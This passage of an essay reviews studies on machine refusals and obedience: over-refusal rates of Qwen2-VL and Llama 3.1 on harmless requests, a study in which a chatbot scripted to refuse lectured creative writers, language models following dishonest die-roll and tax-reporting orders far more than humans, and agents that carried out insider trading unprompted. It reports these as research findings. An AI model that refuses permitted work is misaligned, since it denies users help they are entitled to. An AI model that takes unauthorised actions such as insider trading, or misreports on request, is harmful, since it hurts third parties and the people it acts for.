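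These results roughly fit the idea that a minority of people are uncomfortable with any machine that disobeys. But it is unclear what these people dislike, and they might be just as impatient with a human expert who said "I don't know". They were also no more dissatisfied than others with the individual refusals.

People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than invented ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need for closure. If a company made its chatbot answer everything to please these users, it would give more false answers to the people most likely to believe them.

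### Needless refusals

Chatbots also refuse requests that they could safely have met. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which the model Qwen2-VL fully refused 23.4% of harmless requests, and they based their own chatbot's refusal rate of four in 18 on that result. In another test, a version of Llama 3.1 refused 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer, although it also had the lowest rate of invented answers when it did respond. Both models are old, and the rates vary a lot between models. But the results show that a developer can reduce invented answers by allowing more unnecessary refusals, or the reverse.

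In a sense, all the refusals in the experiment were unnecessary, because the chatbot correctly answered each refused question for another participant. Participants couldn't see this, so the experiment shows how people react to an unanswered question but provides little evidence of how they react to refusals they recognise as unnecessary.

Nahar and colleagues also review experiments on the wording of refusals and the reasons for them. Wester and colleagues found that brief refusals with no further information were especially frustrating. Zheng and colleagues found that users responded better to explained refusals than to direct ones but still preferred the chatbot to comply. Pasch found that users viewed refusals on ethical grounds substantially less favorably than ordinary answers.

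These results don't contradict the warehouse experiment, because chatbot users, like the players in the firefighting game, normally want what they ask for. A bystander reading the same conversation might well approve of a refusal that annoys the user. People presumably also prefer a human assistant who helps over one who doesn't.

### Writers whose chatbot refused to help

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) studied refusals that users knew were unnecessary. They interviewed 22 creative writers, aged 20 to 33, who brought requests from their own work to a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The requests covered planning, drafting and revising, such as asking for an outline, the next part of a story or feedback on the plot.

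The chatbot first did what each writer asked. Then it refused the same requests, at least 18 times in all and in several tones, from romantic to insulting. It told the writers that asking an AI for this was inappropriate and that an AI lacks the human experience the task needs. It also suggested three alternatives, such as visiting a café to look for details of setting.

The chatbot's refusal read "I can't assist with that", but the writers had just seen it assist, so they had good reason to take this as "I won't". The refusal was meant to make them think about when to rely on AI. This is close to constructive disobedience, since the refusal is supposed to serve the writers' deeper aims. But unlike the warehouse robot, the chatbot had no relevant information that the writers lacked.

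By accepting a refusal, Qin and colleagues mean being willing to reconsider the use of AI instead of ignoring the refusal or switching to another system. Whether writers accepted one depended on several things:

- **The task.** Writers were readier to accept a refusal to invent ideas than a refusal to look up facts or correct grammar, which they saw as a computer's job.
- **The timing.** One said that a refusal at the very beginning, when ideas are still unclear, could make people give up. Another disliked refusals once they already knew what they wanted to write.
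- **Beliefs about writing.** Those who valued doing the work themselves were more receptive, and one wanted to be refused in any creative process.
- **The role they wanted the AI to play.** Some wanted a tool, some a friendly collaborator, and some a provocateur who would challenge them.

The last of these bears on the argument that people expect obedience because they see machines as tools. Writers who wanted a tool didn't reject all refusals, but they preferred short, neutral ones that stated what an AI can't do, and they disliked being lectured by something that was, as one put it, "just a tool". Writers who wanted a collaborator could find the same lecture caring. This fits the earlier suggestion that seeing machines as tools makes people object mainly to refusals that look like the machine's own judgment.

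Almost all the writers wanted a refusal to include both an explanation and an alternative. This further supports the view that people want more than a bare "no", although Kuzmenko and Shvai's robots offered to solve the problem themselves, while the chatbot left the writer to do the work.

The writers probably accepted these refusals more readily than they would have at home. They knew in advance that the chatbot would refuse, they had come to discuss it, and they could still get their outline from another chatbot afterwards. Interviews with 22 young writers can help identify what matters to people, but they can't show how common each reaction is. Someone might also accept a refusal, take the advice to visit a café and still choose a chatbot that refuses less often next time.

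### When the machine is obeying someone else

When a shop's chatbot follows the shop's policy and refuses a customer a refund, she may be annoyed, but the chatbot is obeying the shop, as a human clerk applying the same policy would be. Research on how customers react when software or a person turns them down therefore deals mainly with bad news from a company. It can show whether people react worse to a refusal from a machine than from a person, but not whether they think the machine should have obeyed them.

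When a chatbot refuses a request, it is often disobeying the user and obeying someone else. In Qin and colleagues' study, writers instructed the chatbot much as they would an assistant, but it refused because the researchers had told it to. Commercial chatbots likewise refuse some requests because their developers have trained them to. Earp and colleagues call such relationships, which involve a company as well as a user, "layered".

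A fair comparison with humans would match a chatbot that refuses under its developer's policy with an employee who refuses under her employer's policy, not with one who refuses for reasons of conscience.

### Humans and machines that people tell to cheat

People who expect more obedience from machines might be right about how machines behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this, because it tested humans and language models with the same dishonest instructions.

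In one of their tasks, ten die rolls had to be reported, and each paid the reported number in cents. For this task, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a machine to report on their behalf. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, without knowing which kind of agent each instruction was for. They could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the instruction's writer wanted, so honesty could cost them money.

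In a second task, the agents reported someone's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The table shows how often agents followed instructions to cheat as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

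Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so the humans weren't just careless or bad at following directions. The difference also held when each received the instructions meant for the other. In another die-roll test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that humans, unlike machines, find it morally difficult to cheat for someone else. This may be right, but the human agents were also strangers doing a small online task. An employee who could lose her job might obey a dishonest order more often than these agents did.

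The humans who stayed honest did the task without openly refusing, but reported the true figures instead of the false ones they were told to report. This is better for the Red Cross than full cheating, but the person who gave the order might not find out they had been disobeyed until the bonus arrived.

Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings to the models. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness was much less effective than a specific ban on misreporting, which worked best when placed at the end of the user's own message. A model that stops cheating after such a ban is arguably following another instruction, so the result is not good evidence that it would refuse on principle without one.

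### Whether people expect this

These models carried out dishonest orders more readily than humans did, but that doesn't show that people expect them to. Although Köbis and colleagues asked the people who wrote the instructions which agent they expected to match their intentions more closely, the article doesn't include the answers.

The instructions people gave are indirect evidence of what they expected. If they had expected the machine to obey and the human to object, those who wanted to cheat might have saved their dishonest requests for the machine. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of agent. In the tax task, people wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, a small but real difference. However, everyone had first watched videos with examples of honest and dishonest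 reporting for each kind of agent, which may have given the impression that either would follow instructions.

In another of their studies, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported die rolls in the past. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. So people who stand to gain may be more comfortable with a machine that cheats for them than with a human who does. But they chose the agent based on its record and didn't have to give it a dishonest order.

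The compliance figures are also out of date as a guide to current systems, since all four models date from 2023 and 2024. The newer models did not behave consistently better than the older ones, as GPT-4, the oldest, was the easiest to stop with a warning.

Together with the needless refusals, these results suggest that any single expectation of obedience would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. One Llama model refused more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer, while a later one cheated on die rolls in 79% of cases when people told it to. To calibrate their trust, users would need to know which kinds of orders a system refuses. Someone who had seen a chatbot decline a harmless question might wrongly conclude that it would never falsify a tax report.

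### Agents that do more than they should

AI agents can also take actions that nobody authorised. Köbis and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents carried out insider trading of their own accord while pursuing profit. They also describe ride-sharing software, set to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to move elsewhere to create an artificial shortage and raise prices. It isn't always clear that such a system has disobeyed. When participants in the die-roll task set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy, although 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Many people seem happy to let a machine cheat as long as they don't have to tell it to explicitly, so an action that looks unauthorised may be one the person partly wanted.

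Findings about polite, correct refusals don't carry over to cases where an agent acts without permission. An open refusal leaves the pallet where it was, but after an unauthorised trade the money has already moved, and the owner may hear about it from someone else. Any explanation also comes after the harm, so it has to serve a different purpose. People could therefore trust a robot more for refusing to block an exit and still be right to worry about an agent that acts without permission. An agent's willingness to refuse bad orders is also weak evidence that it will stay within the limits of good ones.
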